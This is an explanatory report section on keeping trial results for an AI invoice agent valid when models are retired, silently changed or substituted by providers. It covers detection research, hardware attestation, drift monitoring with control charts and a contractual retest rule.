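AI companies also retire pinned versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would remove Claude Opus 4.5 from its API 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. It also gave 60 days' notice for Claude Haiku 3 earlier in 2026. Anthropic emails affected customers, but the customer for the invoice agent is probably the vendor, which would have to pass the message on.

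An intermediary may drop a model on a different schedule from the developer's. GitHub (2026) scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4.5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, for 1 September 2026, nearly five months before Anthropic's own date.

Sixty days is a tight deadline for a new trial. At 300 small invoices a week, the invoice agent's draft stage takes about 11 days to reach 473 cases, and the approval stage takes another four weeks. That leaves less than three weeks to choose a replacement and fix any problems. Anthropic advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date, and the company using the agent can start by replaying old invoices as soon as a likely successor comes out.

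### Changes behind the same name

A trial result can stop being valid even if the model's name hasn't changed, because the model can start to perform differently. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice, reports that a bug degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a greater impact from 29 August. The bug was one of three faults that Anthropic found at the time, none of which a trial in July could have predicted. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that some requests had gone to the wrong servers, and that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, but the share was far lower for most of the period.

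In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change without notice. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so they compared each day with the next and reported a change only if the difference was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

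The method detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in openly available models. It detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but with only 6.9 years of combined observation, that result is still compatible with each endpoint changing about once every two years. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. Some of the changes may have been harmless, since the method detects any lasting difference, including one caused by new hardware. It also requires an API that reveals token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed them.

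A later method needs only the text of the model's replies. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model usually starts its reply to a given prompt with the same word each time. For some prompts, though, two words are almost tied, and the reply may start with either. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for such prompts and checked each day whether the replies still varied.

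Over 23 days, one study found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. One of these matched a public announcement by the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model. A customer who had pinned the old version would have received the new one, and might have learned of the switch only from the announcement. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. But the study left out expensive endpoints, and its method can fail when a provider hides the model's reasoning, so the method may not work on the leading commercial models.

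### Tests for a substituted model

Comparing an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior can't reveal a model substitution that was there from the start, and may miss one that affects only a few requests. A provider may send some requests to a cheaper model to save money, or to a less busy one when demand is high. Suppose the advertised model gets 1% of invoices wrong and the cheaper one 6%. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to the cheaper model during the trial, the overall error rate is 1.5%. If it later sends three-tenths, the rate rises to 2.5%, so the trial result applies only to the mix of models used during the trial.

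Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a test that compares an endpoint's replies with the known patterns of the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the resellers. These figures don't apply to documented channels such as the large cloud companies, which the study excluded, but they are a good reason to ask a vendor where it buys its model.

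Simple checks for whether a model has been swapped are unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models asked about their identity gave at most a family name and a developer, and that a hidden instruction could often make them misidentify themselves. Programs trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the two sets of replies did better on larger models, but lost almost all its power when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed copy.

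*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports a more sensitive test for partial substitution. The auditor sends 200 requests and uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An honest provider may use different settings from the auditor's, which shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor first corrects for this shift. The auditor then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The provider fails if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

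The table shows how often the test detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B when the auditor used the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
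| Model from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations, which covered two claimed models and two kinds of request. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release, a plausible choice for a provider. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints with no substitution. At that rate, weekly audits would produce three or four false alarms a year, so a customer should repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone.

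The researchers created the substitutions themselves by mixing replies from different models, so the results don't show how many providers cheat. The test costs under $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes of computing. But it needs the claimed model's weights, so only the developers of models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra can run it on them.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation would give a customer better evidence of which version is running than any test of the replies. Some processors can run software in a protected area, where even the provider can't alter it unnoticed. The hardware measures the software and model weights loaded there and signs the measurement. The customer then compares the measurement with a published value for the expected version.

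Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way on one Nvidia processor. With 64 requests at once, it produced text 2.9% more slowly than usual, and the wait for the first word was 16% longer. The slowdown therefore seems tolerable, but providers have to offer the service and publish values to compare against. The customer must also trust the hardware maker.

A valid attestation shows which software ran, but not whether it does the job well. If the invoice agent's instructions and supplier database are outside the protected area, the vendor can change them without affecting the attestation.

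### What an ordinary customer can do

The company can require the vendor to use a pinned model from a documented source and to announce every change in advance. It should also record the model name returned with each reply. That name is only the provider's claim, but the company can use it to catch model changes that appear in the name and that nobody announced.

The company can also rerun the same 50 invoices every week, clearing the agent's memory each time, and compare the decisions with those from the trial. If repeat runs in the trial differed from the usual decision on 2% of invoices, one difference in 50 is normal, but five or more would occur by chance in only about three of every 1,000 reruns.

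The company could apply the idea of near-ties by including a few invoices on which the agent was undecided. If the agent flagged an invoice in 10 of 20 runs during the trial and now flags it in all 20, something has almost certainly changed. The company should then check whether the agent has become worse, since the change alone doesn't show that. It should also replace some of the invoices occasionally, because a dishonest provider could recognise repeated requests and send only those to the right model.

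### Monitoring after the trial

Hospitals have a similar problem when an AI tool passes its first tests and is then used on different patients. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources on how to monitor such tools. About two-thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations, and only nine reported that a method had been tested or used in a clinic. The one official guideline offered limited advice and seemed to assume that hospitals could easily find out whether each prediction was right. The searches ended in 2023, so there is probably more evidence now.

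The review distinguishes direct measures, such as the error rate, from indirect ones, such as changes in the inputs or outputs. A company needs both, because direct measures show how well the agent is doing but are slow. Suppose a clerk checks 60 random payments a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. If the company raises an alarm at 16 errors in 1,000 checked payments, it has about an 84% chance of noticing the rise, but those 1,000 checks take 17 weeks.

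Indirect measures cover every invoice and are available immediately. The company could track the share of invoices the agent flags, the share it can't process, and the mix of formats and suppliers. But Andersen and colleagues warn that changes in these measures are an unreliable guide to performance. The agent may flag more invoices because it has become worse or because suppliers are making more mistakes.

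Even the share of flags that are correct can mislead. Suppose the agent flags 90% of faulty invoices and 1% of good ones. If 10 of 500 invoices are faulty, about 65% of its flags are correct. If suppliers become more careful and only 5 in 500 are faulty, that share falls to about 48%, although the agent is as good as before.

A control chart helps distinguish a real change, or drift, from noise. Suppose the agent flagged an average of 20 invoices a week during the trial. If the invoices are independent, the weekly number has a standard deviation of about 4.4. On a Shewhart chart, the simplest kind, a number more than three standard deviations from the average counts as an alarm, which here means below 7 or above 33. A week with 27 flags is within those limits, so it can be treated as noise.

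This chart is slow to detect small shifts. If the average rises to 25 flags a week, the chart will take about 22 weeks to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small differences. Each week, the company adds the number of flags to a running total and subtracts 22.5, but never lets the total fall below zero. If the alarm is set at a total of 20, the CUSUM chart would detect the same rise in about eight weeks, without more false alarms. Real invoices vary more at the end of the month, so the company should base the limits on the variation it saw in the trial.

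Some outcomes arrive late. The company may not learn that it paid a fraudster until the real supplier complains a month later. If it counts complaints at the start of April, March's payments will look better than January's because there has been less time for complaints to arrive. It should compare the two months over the same length of time after payment, for example by counting only the complaints received within 30 days of each payment.

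An earlier event can sometimes stand in for the outcome. Andersen and colleagues cite a proposal to monitor a model that predicts death within 30 days by counting deaths within five days. For invoices, the company could count suppliers' queries in the first week, after checking that such queries have predicted later losses.

Refused payments never lead to a loss, so later losses can't show whether the agent was right to flag them. Someone should check a sample of the refused payments against the documents.

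### Deciding in advance which changes need new evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers plan for changes before they happen. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer asks for permission to make certain future changes when it first applies to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

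- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects on the device.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one (*AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner).

For a hospital tool, such a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new machine, provided that the retrained version reaches a stated accuracy on scans it has never seen. The manufacturer sets the test before retraining, so it can't choose one that the new version happens to pass. However, the plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw, and a bad version can still pass if the tests are weak.

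A company buying an invoice agent can use the same approach. Unlike a device manufacturer, which controls its own changes, the company depends on the vendor and the model's developer to tell it about theirs, so its plan also needs a rule for unexplained changes in the agent's behaviour.

### A retest rule for the invoice agent

The company could write the following rule into its contract with the vendor.

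| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A different model or model version; a higher payment limit or a new kind of task; fewer human checks than in the trial | Full trial |
| Edited instructions; a changed tool or database; a new invoice format; the same model from another provider; an alarm from monitoring or from the weekly 50 invoices | Short replay |
| A new price; a newly approved supplier whose invoices resemble those in the trial; more invoices, up to the number in the trial's busiest week | Neither |

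A full trial starts again at the draft stage, but only for the skills the change could affect. If the company raises the payment limit, it has to test the agent on larger invoices but not on letters to suppliers. A new model could affect every skill, so all of them have to be tested again.

For a short replay, the company takes 299 random recent invoices and adds some planted faults and attempted frauds. It compares the changed agent's decisions with those of the version that passed the full trial, using stored decisions if that version is no longer available. The changed agent passes if it makes no wrong approval that the earlier version avoided. Passing on the 299 random invoices shows, at 95% confidence, that the change causes new wrong approvals on fewer than 1% of invoices. If the agent fails, the company either rejects the change or runs a full trial.

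The company should always compare a new version with the one that passed the full trial. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten small changes could each make the agent slightly worse and still pass.

When invoices arrive in a new format, the system has to be tested on a sample in that format, and the clerk should approve those invoices until there are enough for the test. After an alarm, if the inputs have changed, it isn't enough for the system to process old invoices again without errors. The sample must include the invoices that caused the alarm.

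Some changes can't wait for a test, such as an urgent security fix or the replacement of a model that suddenly becomes unavailable. The company can install these at once and return the agent to the approval stage until it passes the required test.
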